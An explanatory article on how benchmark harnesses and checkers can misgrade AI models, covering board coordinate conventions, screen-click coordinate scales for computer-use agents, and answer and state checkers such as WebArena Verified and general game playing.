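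For n = 9, this comes to 17 of 81 cells, or 21%. The harness accepts moves to the other 64 but places each one a step away diagonally from the cell the model chose. The rejected share falls as the board grows, from 5 of 9 cells (56%) in noughts and crosses to 37 of 361 (10%) on a full-sized Go board and 127 of 4,096 (3%) on a 64-by-64 grid.

Seven of the fifteen ways to misread a coordinate pair always give a cell on the board, while the eight with the wrong starting number each place 17 cells off it. A long game will probably expose a wrong starting number, since ten moves spread evenly over a 9-by-9 board would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of those 17 cells. But someone reading the record would see only a model that occasionally tried to play off the board, which looks like poor play.

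If the model counts from 0 and the harness counts from 1, the harness subtracts 1 from the model's coordinate to index its stored board, so 0 becomes −1. Python, the language of many harnesses, treats −1 as the last item in a list. Without an explicit bounds check, a move in the first row would land in the last row without causing an error.

Checking whether the chosen cell is free catches some further mistakes. In games where players place stones, a misread move usually lands on an empty cell early on. As the board fills, more misread moves hit occupied cells and the harness rejects them as illegal. A wrong coordinate convention therefore makes rejected moves cluster late in the game. That pattern was a reason to blame the models in Game Arena's chess, but it would be much weaker evidence against them in a placement game.

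Models can swap axes too, and their errors are just as hard to notice. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how AI agents work together, describes two agents that had to agree on a route across a 7-by-7 street map. Only one of them could see the walls, and it listed six of them with row and column swapped, so that the wall at (3,1) became (1,3). All six false positions were within the map's bounds. The list also included (1,1) and (3,3), which a swap leaves unchanged. The other agent corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the false ones affected the route they agreed on. The first agent had misread its own map, so the harness was not at fault. A benchmark would be right to count the failure, but someone who saw only the route could not tell it from a harness error.

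### When the prompt and the environment disagree

A model can follow the prompt's convention and still play in the wrong place, as in the noughts-and-crosses game with reversed rows. In Kaggle's example of this bug, rows are numbered 1 to 9, so row r in the prompt is row 10−r in the environment. A stone meant for row 2 from the top lands in row 8.

Whether a model is misled by the instructions may depend on what else the prompt contains. If the harness prints the board with the environment's own row labels, the labels contradict the instructions, and only a model that relies on the labels will play correctly. Without labels, the model can't know on its first move that the instructions are wrong. It could later work out the true numbering by comparing the new board with its last move. A strong model might do this in a turn or two, while a weaker one might play in the wrong rows all game. The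 score would then partly measure how well each model copes with incorrect instructions.

Kaggle's guide rightly tells authors to explain the coordinate system, but its sample explanation, "columns are letters a-h, rows are numbers 1-9", leaves out whether row 1 is at the top or the bottom. If an author copied it, the model would have to guess.

ARC Prize has numbered rows in both directions in its own games. SnakeBench, in which 50 models played about 2,800 games of Snake against one another, numbered rows 0 to 9 from the bottom up. ARC-AGI-3 puts row 0 at the top. Code moved from one to the other without flipping the rows would reverse every vertical position, but the coordinates would still be in range.

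The models in SnakeBench answered with a direction, such as "down", so the harness had no coordinates to interpret. The models still had to understand the coordinate system, because the prompt gave the positions of the apples and snakes as number pairs. In one response that ARC Prize published, DeepSeek's snake is at (3,4) with an apple at (3,3), and the model correctly moves down. A model that assumed rows were numbered from the top would have moved up, away from the apple. ARC Prize reports that models needed a clear explanation of the grid and often confused coordinates, for example by moving in the wrong direction, which it attributes to the difficulty of spatial reasoning over text. Since the prompt labelled the rows, the models probably made these mistakes themselves, rather than being misgraded by the harness.

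### Clicks in ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, a misread coordinate is even less likely to cause an error message. Some games accept the action ACTION6, which takes an x and a y from 0 to 63. According to ARC Prize's documentation, players can see whether this action is available but not which positions respond to it, so there is no list of legal clicks to compare with the model's choice. In the documentation's sample game, where the player clicks on coloured shapes to remove them, a click on an empty cell changes nothing and still counts as a completed action.

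The documentation also uses the word "grid" in two ways. The reference page for ACTION6 calls x and y "zero-based grid coordinates", but the sample game treats them as display positions and converts them into cells of the current level. Its first level is 8 by 8 cells, so if the level fills the 64-by-64 display, each cell covers 8 positions in each direction. A model that sent (5,3) to click cell (5,3) would then click the top-left cell, because positions 0 to 7 all belong to the first column or row. The same would happen for every other cell, so a model that had solved the puzzle could choose the right cells and still make almost no progress.

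The sample code also silently reads a missing x or y as 0. If an agent's harness sent the numbers as "col" and "row" instead, this code would click the top-left corner. The reference page lists x and y as required fields, so ARC Prize's server may well reject such a request before it reaches the game. An agent running the game locally might not have that protection.

These are ways in which an agent's harness could go wrong. The documentation does not report a case in which one did.

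### How often it happens

Few sources measure how often these faults occur. Kaggle counted how often its parsers extracted the wrong answer, but gives no counts for over-aggressive normalisation or reversed rows. ARC Prize says coordinate confusion is frequent in SnakeBench, but gives no figure. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report retries in chess, but their totals combine badly written moves with illegal ones.

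*AutoHarness* has the same limitation. It uses a language model to write the harness code and improves that code using the environment's feedback on attempted moves, favouring code with a high share of legal moves. This process could fix a notation mismatch without anyone noticing it, because the share of legal moves doesn't distinguish bad notation from bad play.

*Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) tested spatial reasoning on text grids and provides one of the few figures for grid tasks. About 10% of the responses from GPT-4o, now an old model, were incomplete or unreadable to the parser, and error rates rose with grid size. The 10% figure measures parse failures and doesn't show how many readable coordinates the harness placed in the wrong cell.

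Errors that models make themselves are better measured. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) asked models to locate cells on boards shown as images, then added row and column labels along the border without changing the cells. With the labels, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reached an accuracy of 75.4%, up from 23.3%, and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct reached 88.8%, up from 29.6%. On mazes drawn in flat colours without grid lines, GPT-6.1 improved from 43.3% to 88.8%. The study concludes that models can read printed labels but often miscount rows and columns. Accuracy also fell on larger boards, from 40.4% on 6-by-6 boards to 8.8% on 12-by-12 boards for the smaller Qwen model.

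A model that miscounts cells can make errors that look much like those from a harness that numbers rows and columns from the wrong starting number. Both can put answers one cell away from the target, and one-cell offsets made up 75% of the larger Qwen model's errors and 47% of the smaller one's. But a wrong starting number moves every answer by the same diagonal step, while miscounts should vary in direction and leave some answers correct. Anyone with the replays can check by plotting the offsets and looking for a constant step.

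*Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) found that switching the coordinate convention for positions in images changed some scores by as much as a model upgrade did.

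## Screen coordinates and click targets

A computer-use agent receives a screenshot, decides what to click and writes the position as a pair of numbers, and the harness moves the mouse there. Axis order and direction matter as they do on a board, but a screen adds a problem of scale. A 1920-by-1080 screen has about two million pixels, but the model often receives a smaller copy of the image, and many models don't give positions in pixels at all.

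### One point, four sets of numbers

A model can give a point in pixels of the original screenshot, in pixels of a resized copy, as fractions of the width and height from 0 to 1, or on a scale from 0 to 1000. A value on the 0–1000 scale is the fraction multiplied by 1000 and rounded. *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025), which describes a model for locating click targets, gives two reasons for choosing this scale: the range is the same on every screen, and the "0." at the start of a fraction carries no information. On a screen 1920 pixels wide, one step is 1.92 pixels, so rounding shifts the point horizontally by at most about one pixel.

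The harness has to turn the model's answer (x, y) into a click at (X, Y) on a screen W pixels wide and H pixels high:

- For pixels of a copy that is w wide and h high, X = x × W/w and Y = y × H/h.
- For fractions, X = x × W and Y = y × H.
- For the 0 to 1000 scale, X = x × W/1000 and Y = y × H/1000.

Suppose a 1920-by-1080 screen has a button 120 pixels wide and 40 high, centred three-quarters of the way across and three-quarters of the way down. On the 0 to 1000 scale, its centre is (750, 750). If the harness converts these coordinates to pixels, it gets 750 × 1920/1000 = 1440 and 750 × 1080/1000 = 810, the centre of the button. If it treats (750, 750) as pixels, the click lands 690 pixels too far left and 60 pixels too high, and the benchmark records a miss even though the model located the button correctly.

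| Convention | Model's answer for this button | Result if the harness treats it as screen pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels of the screenshot | (1440, 810) | Hits the centre |
| Pixels of a 1456-by-819 copy | (1092, 614) | 348 pixels too far left, 196 too high |
| Fractions | (0.75, 0.75) | Lands in the top-left corner of the screen |
| 0 to 1000 | (750, 750) | 690 pixels too far left, 60 too high |

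Some models write y before x, and some return a box, so the harness has to work out a point to click, usually the centre. *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) uses one prompt that asks for a box as (x0, y0, x1, y1) and another that asks for a centre point as (x, y), both in fractions with three decimal places.

### What the main model families use

According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude gives coordinates in pixels of the image after resizing it, so they don't always match the screen's pixels. On the standard tier, neither side can exceed 1,568 pixels, and the image can use at most 1,568 visual tokens, each covering a patch of 28 by 28 pixels. A 1920-by-1080 screenshot would need 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens, so Claude shrinks it to 1456 by 819. A developer who considered only the limit on the sides would expect 1568 by 882 and use the wrong ratio to convert Claude's coordinates to screen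 coordinates. The click meant for the button would land 103 pixels too far left and 58 too high.

Claude's high-resolution tier has larger limits and accepts the same screenshot at full size. If someone upgraded the model and left the old conversion in place, the harness would scale up coordinates that were already correct. A click at (1440, 810) would move to (1899, 1068), close to the bottom-right corner. The newer model would seem much worse at clicking than the old one.

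Gemini's computer-use tool returns x and y on the 0 to 1000 scale, in separate named fields that avoid confusion about their order. Google's documentation includes code to convert the values, but the same page also describes them as "pixel coordinates scaled to the height and width of the screen", which could lead a developer to skip the conversion. Outside this tool, Gemini can give y first. An independent tester who blogs as andersonbcdefg points out that Google trained it to give points and boxes in that order, and that many people therefore don't realise it can locate things in images.

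Browserless, a company that runs browsers for automated use, says that OpenAI's computer-use tool returns pixels, as Anthropic's does. It says the most common mistake developers make when adapting an OpenAI or Anthropic agent to Gemini is sending Gemini's coordinates to the mouse without converting them. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* checked some conventions by asking models for the centre of a single black dot in a 1600-by-1000 image. GPT-5.4 was within 1.4 pixels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered in the coordinates of a 1389-by-868 copy of the image and was within 2.3 pixels after conversion.

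Alibaba's Qwen models changed coordinate conventions between generations. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) converted its training data to raw pixels because Qwen2.5-VL uses them. *MedSPOT* (2026), a test of clicking in medical software, divides Qwen3-VL's coordinates by 1000. A harness written for Qwen2.5-VL would therefore misplace nearly every Qwen3-VL click. *MedSPOT* also covers AGUVIS and UGround, which use fractions.

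### Inside the box or not

Grounding means finding the screen position that matches an instruction. A typical grounding benchmark gives the model a screenshot and an instruction, and stores a rectangle around the correct target. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) uses the standard rule that a click is correct if its coordinates, in pixels of the original image, fall inside the rectangle. The agent doesn't have to finish a task, so the benchmark doesn't need to check the computer's final state.

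This rule treats a click 5 pixels outside the box the same as one on the other side of the screen. Jahin and Parvez therefore also report a looser score, which accepts any click within twice the target's diagonal of its centre. This helps separate near misses from clicks on the wrong element. An answer on the wrong scale would still fail, because the 120-by-40 button has a diagonal of about 126 pixels and the unconverted click misses its centre by 693.

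Small conversion errors matter when targets are small. Claude pads every image on the bottom and right edges until both sides are multiples of 28, so a 1456 × 819 image becomes 1456 × 840. Anthropic tells developers to convert coordinates with the size before padding. Using 840 by mistake would put a click meant for Y = 810 about 20 pixels too high, just enough to miss a small button or graze its top edge. X would still be correct because padding doesn't change this image's width. Other pipelines need the padded size. *PixelOne* (2026), for example, treats its base models' 0 to 1000 coordinates as positions on the padded image and then maps them back to the original.

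A benchmark can also require a box from a model that gives only points. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) requires boxes in 134 of 500 tasks about text in documents. A correct box must cover at least 90% of the target, and at least 70% of the box must lie within the target. Specialist models that natively return a point score zero on all 134, which caps their score on the text tasks at 73.2%. Those zeros are fair if the tasks are meant to test whether a model can outline text, but they don't show whether it found the right text.

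### How the errors look

Numbering a board from the wrong starting number shifts every answer by the same amount. Using the wrong scale for screen coordinates causes an error that grows with distance from the top-left corner, where all the conventions agree. The main faults produce different error patterns on a 1920-by-1080 screen.

| Fault | Where the clicks go | Clue in the record |
|---|---|---|
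| Harness reads pixels of a smaller copy as screen pixels | Towards the top left, by the same proportion on both axes | No click lies beyond the copy's width or height |
| Harness reads 0 to 1000 as screen pixels | Towards the top left, to 52% of the intended X and 93% of the intended Y | No coordinate exceeds 1000 |
| Harness reads screen pixels as 0 to 1000 | Away from the top left | About half of all positions land off the screen |
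| Harness swaps x and y on the 0 to 1000 scale | Across the line from the top-left to the bottom-right corner | Every click stays on the screen |
| Harness swaps x and y in pixels | To the position with the two numbers exchanged | Targets in the right-hand 44% of the screen land below it |

Swapping x and y leaves equal coordinates unchanged, as on a board, so the button at (750, 750) would not reveal the swap. A target at (750, 250) would, because its correct position is pixel (1440, 270) and the swapped click lands at (480, 810).

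Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) lists clicks that are consistently off in one direction as a symptom of mismatched image sizes. The size of the error varies across the screen, so a fixed correction would work in only one part of it. The guide also warns that Mac screenshots often have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinates used for clicking. A harness that ignores this places every click twice as far from the top-left corner as it should be.

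Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, traced a coordinate error in an agent for a web-research contest. The organisers' template code treated the model's coordinates as pixels of the full 1920-by-1080 screen. In Han's first full run, none of 1,312 clicks fell to the right of X = 1440 or below Y = 810, although that region makes up 44% of the screen. Han then sent the model, Claude Opus 4.6, an artificial image with six markers at known positions. Its coordinates had to be multiplied by 1.324 horizontally and 1.350 vertically to match the markers, which suggested that the API was shrinking the image to about 1440 by 810. When Han sent an image of that size, the factors were almost exactly 1.

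Han fixed the problem by shrinking screenshots before sending them and scaling the returned coordinates back up. On a real page, clicks that had missed three targets by 122 to 189 pixels now landed within 1 to 5 pixels of them. On 24 development tasks, successes rose from 8 to 20, and the share of tasks that ran out of steps fell from 67% to 4%. The new version included other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to the coordinate fix because misplaced clicks had kept the agent stuck in loops.

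In principle, an agent can correct itself, since the next screenshot shows that its click did nothing. But in two-thirds of Han's tasks, the agent ran out of steps before correcting itself, and the failures looked like reasoning errors.

Anthropic's API now rejects oversized screenshots from its computer-use tools. It still resizes ordinary images unless the developer chooses to receive an error instead. Problems with resized images are also common in research code. Jahin and Parvez had to rescale 1,297 of 1,581 answers (82%) from a Claude Sonnet model on ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding benchmark with high-resolution screenshots.

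### Guessing the scale from the numbers

When a model's convention is unclear, a harness can't reliably infer it from the size of the numbers. A coordinate above 1000 must be in pixels because it can't be on the 0 to 1000 scale, but a coordinate of 1000 or less could be on either scale. On a 1920-by-1080 screen, both pixel coordinates are at most 1000 in about 48% of positions. If a model meant pixel (750, 750), a harness that guessed the 0 to 1000 scale would click at (1440, 810). Checking for coordinates above 1000 is nearly useless on a 1024-by-768 image, where only about 2% of positions have one.

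*Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* tried this rule on Gemini 4. The task was to mark every copy of a symbol on architectural drawings and floor plans, which pose the same problem of scale as interfaces. When the prompt asked for pixels, Gemini 4 mixed conventions. Of its 94 answers, 14 contained numbers above 1000, and most of the others seemed to be on the 0 to 1000 scale. The study measured recall, the share of symbols found, under several interpretations of the coordinates.

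| Scale requested | How the study read the answers | Recall on drawings | Recall on floor plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | All as pixels | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Pixels | All as 0 to 1000 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Pixels | As pixels if any number exceeded 1000, otherwise as 0 to 1000 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 0 to 1000 | All as 0 to 1000 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Guessing the scale helped on the drawings but not on the floor plans, and it was far worse than asking for the right scale. The first three rows are based on different readings of the same responses, while the last is based on new responses to a prompt with only two sentences changed. The model may have pointed more accurately when it could use its usual scale, so the harness's misreadings might not explain the whole gap.

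Claude Sonnet 5.5 was also inconsistent in that study, but only on images above its size limit, where it sometimes answered in pixels of the original and sometimes in pixels of the resized copy. The study used whichever reading put more points on dark ink. That makes sense for line drawings but would be much less reliable on a screenshot, where almost any point falls on something.

### When a model ignores the requested scale

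Sacco and colleagues provide the clearest measurement for interfaces. PointerBench has 1,500 tasks, such as clicking on a spreadsheet cell or between two letters, on screenshots of 1024 by 768 pixels. Its prompt gives the image size, asks for absolute pixel coordinates and forbids normalised ones. Two Qwen models and Gemini 3.7 Flash still answered mostly on the 0 to 1000 scale. The study scored the original answers, then converted them to pixels and scored them again.

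| Model | Official score | Score after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.1% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 1.5% | 31.9% |

On an image this size, the horizontal error is small, at most 24 pixels, because 1000 is close to 1024. The vertical error is much larger. A target halfway down, at Y = 384, becomes 500 on the model's scale, so the unconverted click lands 116 pixels too low. Targets below about Y = 590 get Y values past the bottom of the image.

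Gemini officially ranks second to last of the ten models in the study's main comparison, but its converted score would put it third, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (77.7%). Sacco and colleagues report conversions for only these three models, so the cause of Kimi K2.5's 5.7% score is still unclear.

The models broke a clearly stated rule, and Sacco and colleagues calculate the official scores without converting the coordinates because they want answers that a computer can execute directly. But anyone who used Gemini to operate a computer would add the conversion, which takes one line of code for each axis. The 3.1% figure is therefore a badly misleading measure of whether Gemini can find things on a screen.

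The comparison with specialist models is harder to defend. The study tested 39 configurations of specialist grounding models, each with its own native prompt and parser, but gave the general models a single shared prompt. A specialist with a native 0 to 1000 scale could therefore have its coordinates converted, while Gemini's were not. The specialist UI-Venus-2-9B scored 54.5% against Qwen3.8 Max's official 2.8%, but Qwen is slightly ahead after its coordinates are converted.

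### Showdown Clicks

A model that is good at clicking can score low for reasons other than misread coordinates. The explanation is less certain for Showdown Clicks, a benchmark from the start-up General Agents. Its dataset page, *showdown clicks*, describes 5,679 left clicks that people made while using Macs, of which General Agents released 557 in March 2025. Each example has a screenshot, a short instruction such as "click on share icon" and a box around the acceptable positions. The score is the percentage of clicks inside the box.

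The tester wrote that the largest Qwen2.5-VL model, with 72 billion parameters, had a published score of 20%. The dataset page gives 24.78%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 28%. General Agents' two models scored 72.89% and 77.56%. The tester assumed the benchmark was very hard, then ran it on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and got 50%.

The tester attributes the difference mainly to the prompt. General Agents seems to have adapted its prompt from an official Qwen example, which offered the model many actions, including scrolling, waiting, dragging and typing. The tester's prompt allowed only a click, stated the image size and asked for the point in XML. XML worked much better than a plain "(x, y)", even though both formats can express the same coordinates.

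The post does not show that General Agents' harness used the wrong scale or swapped the axes. The tester changed several things at once and does not report rerunning the 72-billion-parameter model, so the effect of each change is unknown. Some of the larger model's failures may have been attempts to scroll or wait, which a click benchmark would probably count as misses. *PixelOne* counts actions without coordinates as misses for one of the models it tests. The tester was also fine-tuning the small model for this kind of task, and the post implies, but does not state, that the 50% result came from the original version.

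Even so, it would be surprising if a model 24 times larger were really half as good at clicking. The published figure is better evidence of how Qwen2.5-VL performs with that prompt than of how well it can find a button. The tester saw a similar gap on OSWorld-G, another grounding benchmark, where the small model scored 43%, compared with a published 27%.

### Does the format change the model's aim?

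Converting stored answers shows how many correct clicks the harness misread, but not whether asking for a different format would have produced better clicks. XML did better than plain pairs in the tester's runs, and Gemini 4 improved when the prompt requested its usual scale. Both results suggest that changing the requested format can improve the clicks.

*What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers more controlled evidence, though not from interfaces. It had models choose an object's location from a set of described positions, so they didn't have to write a precise coordinate. In one artificial task, accuracy was 15.8 points higher when the positions were in normalised coordinates than when they were in pixels. Prompt length doesn't explain this, since the normalised prompt was slightly longer. The advantage disappeared in a model with different training,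 so no single scale is best for every model.

Visual coordinate aids don't always make clicks more accurate. Row and column labels greatly improved accuracy on the boards in *Lost in the Grid*, but Anthropic found no reliable gain from drawing a coordinate grid over screenshots. With a grid, the model still has to locate a point between the lines, and the lines may cover small targets.

These results favour asking each model for the format it normally uses, as *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) does for phone screenshots. It tells Claude to use a frame of 705 by 1567, gives two specialist model families the screenshot's actual pixel size and asks all other models for a 1000-by-1000 scale. Google made a similar adjustment when it tested Claude alongside its own model on Android tasks. Claude's click action takes both coordinates in one array, so Google defined the extra long-press action that way too,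 instead of using separate x and y fields.

The drawback is that the harness author has to know every model's convention and keep up with changes. *GUIGuard-Bench*'s default of 1000 by 1000 would suit Qwen3-VL but not Qwen2.5-VL if the older model still answered in pixels. Separate prompts avoid penalizing a model for its usual convention, as a shared prompt does, but a single wrong entry in the author's list can misplace the clicks of a whole model family.

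## Checking answers and final states

Even if every move and click goes where the model intended, a benchmark can still mark a correct result as a failure. Outside games, the checker usually compares the agent's answer, or the state the agent leaves behind, with a reference that the task's author stored in advance. A correct result can usually take several forms, but the reference often contains only one.

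WebArena is a widely used benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop and a forum. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses WebArena's checkers, defines the three kinds of checker. `string_match` compares the agent's written answer with a reference answer. `url_match` compares the address of the last page with a reference address. `program_html` compares the contents of a particular page element with the expected contents after the agent has acted.

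All three checks can reject a result that is equivalent to the reference. An agent may report 3.5 km where the reference has 3.46 km, or list the right five products in another order. A sales report at an address ending in `?from=2023-02-01&to=2023-02-28` would usually also open with the two parameters swapped, but the text of the address would differ. `program_html` finds elements with locators, which describe an element's place in the page's code. After a redesign, a locator may find nothing even though the agent's order has gone through.

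Checkers that inspect files can also reject correct work. Suppose a task asks for a bold heading in a document. An agent can make the words bold directly or apply a heading style that includes bold. The page looks the same, but the file stores the formatting differently, so a checker written for one method may reject the other.

Some checkers also examine how the agent reached its answer. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark in which web agents gather and organise information, 68% of the 110 tasks include a check that the agent visited relevant websites. An agent that found the same fact on a site outside the expected set would fail that check. The check is reasonable when the task names the site, but harder to defend when the task asks only for the fact.

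### Text, types and meaning

The strictest comparison is `exact_match`, which accepts only the reference text. WebArena's `must_include` accepts any answer that contains the reference, so "The total is 12" passes when the reference is "12". Taken literally, the rule would also accept "112" or an answer that listed every possible option. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests web agents on older and newer versions of websites, adds a `must_exclude` check that can catch such answers.

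A type-aware checker converts each value to its proper type before comparing it, so dates are compared as dates and numbers as numbers. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, a guide to a revised version of WebArena, gives the example of a task about monthly order counts. The agent abbreviates some months ("Jan", "Feb"), spells out others ("March"), and gives the counts as whole numbers. The checker converts the months to "january", "february" and "march" and the counts to decimals such as 12.0, which match the reference.

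Comparison by meaning uses a language model as the grader. WebArena's version, `fuzzy_match`, prompts the model to judge whether the answer and the reference are equivalent. The table applies the three methods to a shortened version of the order task. The reference is 12 orders in January and 7 in February, stored in fields called "month" and "count".

| Agent's answer | Exact text | Type-aware | By meaning |
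|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "Jan" and "Feb" | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Writes 12.0 and 7.0 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Lists February first | Rejects | Accepts if the author marked the order as irrelevant | Probably accepts |
| Calls the second field "orders" | Rejects | Rejects | Probably accepts |
| Gives 13 for January | Rejects | Rejects | Should reject |

Type-aware comparison works only if the author has described the types correctly. *TimeWarp* has separate modes for ordered and unordered lists, and choosing the wrong one can reject a good answer or accept a bad one. Dates, like coordinates, need a convention, because "02/03/2023" means 3 February in the United States and 2 March in Britain. Converting 12 to 12.0 doesn't help when the agent has rounded an answer differently. Handling rounding requires a tolerance, which *The Hard Part Comes After Search* allows for some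 numbers, but with a wide tolerance the check will also accept wrong numbers.

Small error rates add up when a task has many checks. In *TimeWarp*, an answer must pass every check for its task. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* has 2,716 checking steps, or about 25 per task. If a task counted as solved only when all 25 steps passed, and each step independently rejected 1% of correct work, about 22% of perfect runs would fail.

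### A game state as a set of facts

General game playing is a clearer case of equivalence because it defines exactly when two answers are the same. A program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language, GDL (Game Description Language), and has to reason from those rules alone. The game state is a set of facts, such as `(location pacman 5 3)`, which places Pacman at (5,3). The facts can come in any order, but the order inside a fact matters, so `(location pacman 3 5)` is a different position.

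Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the rules of 35 games and asked them, among other tasks, to predict the state after a series of moves. A simulator supplied the correct state. They scored each answer with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of facts shared by the predicted and correct states by the number of distinct facts in either. They also reported the share of answers that matched the correct state exactly, with an index of 1.

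In an invented example, the reference has three facts: `(cell 1 1 x)`, `(cell 2 2 o)` and `(control x)`, which means X moves next.

| Model's answer | Identical text | Identical set | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(control x)` `(cell 2 2 o)` `(cell 1 1 x)` | No | Yes | 3/3 = 1 |
| `(cell 1 1 x)` `(cell 2 2 o)` | No | No | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| `(cell 1 1 x)` `(cell 2 2 o)` `(control o)` | No | No | 2/4 = 0.5 |
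| `cell (1, 1, x)` `cell (2, 2, o)` `control (x)` | No | Unreadable | 0 |

Comparing strings would reject the first answer only because its facts are in a different order. Comparing sets fixes that, but the parser must first split the text into facts. The last answer contains all the right information, but its brackets are in the wrong places. Świechowski and colleagues found real cases of this, such as `score (blue, 5)` for `(score blue 5)`. Their parser tolerated unusual separators but not misplaced brackets, and an answer it couldn't parse scored zero on both measures.

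This seems to have badly distorted the results for one game, battlebrushes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model overall, but Gemini 2.5 Flash often beat it here.

| Moves to simulate | Pro, identical sets | Pro, average Jaccard index | Flash, identical sets | Flash, average Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
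| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Pro's two scores are the same in every row, which can happen only if every imperfect answer scored zero. A model that misunderstood part of the game would still get many facts right, as Flash did, so Pro's zeros almost certainly came from unreadable answers. Simulation mistakes should also build up as the number of moves grows, yet Pro did far better with ten moves than with two.

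In their main results, Świechowski and colleagues attribute the score of 0.30 at five moves to complex interactions in the game that amplify early errors. They give another explanation in their list of common mistakes, where they write that Pro repeatedly used incorrect syntax in this game "despite proper recognition of all relevant facts". The scores fit the second explanation much better.

The prompt for longer simulations may have contributed, because it asked for "GDL format" but included no sample state. In a separate task, the prompt included the current state and asked for the next one in the same format, and 95% of Pro's answers for battlebrushes were identical to the reference. The study did not test whether adding a sample state to the prompt for longer simulations would help.

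Even if all of Pro's unreadable answers for battlebrushes at five moves had been correct, its average share of identical sets over the 35 games would have risen only from 0.734 to 0.754. But anyone who looked at this game alone would conclude that Flash understood it far better.

Even a comparison of sets can treat two positions as different when a person would call them the same. In two small versions of draughts, the initial state lists the white squares. The movement rules never use these facts, and a correct simulator drops them after the first move, but models often keep them. This counts as an error because the prompt asks for the exact state, though the extra facts should make no difference to play.

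The Jaccard index gives partial credit, but it can score wrong answers far too highly. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.973 when predicting the next state in chess, although only 15% of its answers were fully correct. A chess move changes very few squares, so a model could score well by copying the old position.

### What WebArena Verified changed

*WebArena Verified* reports an audit of all 812 WebArena tasks. The revised benchmark keeps the original websites but clarifies ambiguous instructions, corrects misaligned checks and replaces substring matching with type-aware comparison. It also drops the judge model for consistency, because, as ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains, a judge can grade the same answer differently at different times.

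Agents now answer in JSON, with separate fields for the kind of task, whether it succeeded and any data retrieved. The task specifies the names of the data fields. One task asks for objects with "month" and "count" fields, so an agent that writes "orders" instead of "count" has ignored an instruction, whereas before it would have made a reasonable guess.

ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes* illustrates the old ambiguity with a task that asks for the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. One agent replied with a sentence containing a street, town, county, state and postcode. The revised task asks for the name, state and postcode in separate fields. The agent would probably have failed even with the new format, because it said there was only one airport and the revised sample answer lists two.

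Sometimes the revision makes a task easier to check by changing what it tests. In one task, the agent originally had to give the main criticisms of a product. Now it has to give the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check that list exactly, but the agent no longer has to recognise a criticism, and a three-star review may contain several.

To check web addresses and changes to a site, the new checker reads a log of the browser's requests. According to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, it can compare an address parameter by parameter, ignore session codes and read dates as dates. It doesn't depend on page locators, so a redesign is less likely to break it, but it can't confirm that particular text appears on the page. A task author can also require the agent to arrive from a certain page. The guide's example requires it to reach a product through the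 search page, so an agent that opened the product's address directly would fail.

The revision reduced false failures by about 11% for the one baseline agent in the study. That figure reflects all the revision's changes together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of better normalisation. The new checks also remove false passes. In the original benchmark, an agent asked to retrieve data could pass just by reaching the right page, but the revised checker also requires it to report the data. An agent's score can therefore fall even though the checker rejects fewer correct answers.

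Checkers that read browser requests create a new kind of false failure. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests Baya, an agent that can use a website's programming interface instead of clicking through its pages. Baya can create the forum post that a task requests, but the checker marks this as a failure because the browser never sent the expected request. The study therefore kept WebArena's original outcome checks for many tasks and combined them with the revised wording. The task only requires a post, although a benchmark of browser skills may reasonably require agents to use the browser.

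The field names agents must use have changed too, from "action" and "results" in the documentation for version 1.0.0 to "task_type" and "retrieved_data" in the guide for version 2.0.0. An agent built for the old schema could find the right data and still fail under the new one. The cause would be easy to see, because the result file stores the raw, normalised and expected answers together. ServiceNow's toolkit can also regrade stored runs without access to the websites.

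*Web$hell* (2026), which tests a new interface for web agents on the revised benchmark, left out 23 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia files they needed were unavailable.

### How often checkers reject correct work

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared six experts' labels for 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks with the official checkers' results. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the checkers' passes, but the checkers passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful.

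The study also tested 12 judges based on language models, which read the record of a run and decided whether the agent had succeeded. They recognised between 72% and 90% of the successes, but even the most precise judge was right about only 70% of the runs it passed. These judges used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their task was harder than that of `fuzzy_match`, which has a reference answer to compare with. Still, the results show why replacing a strict checker with a judge can reduce false failures but add false passes.

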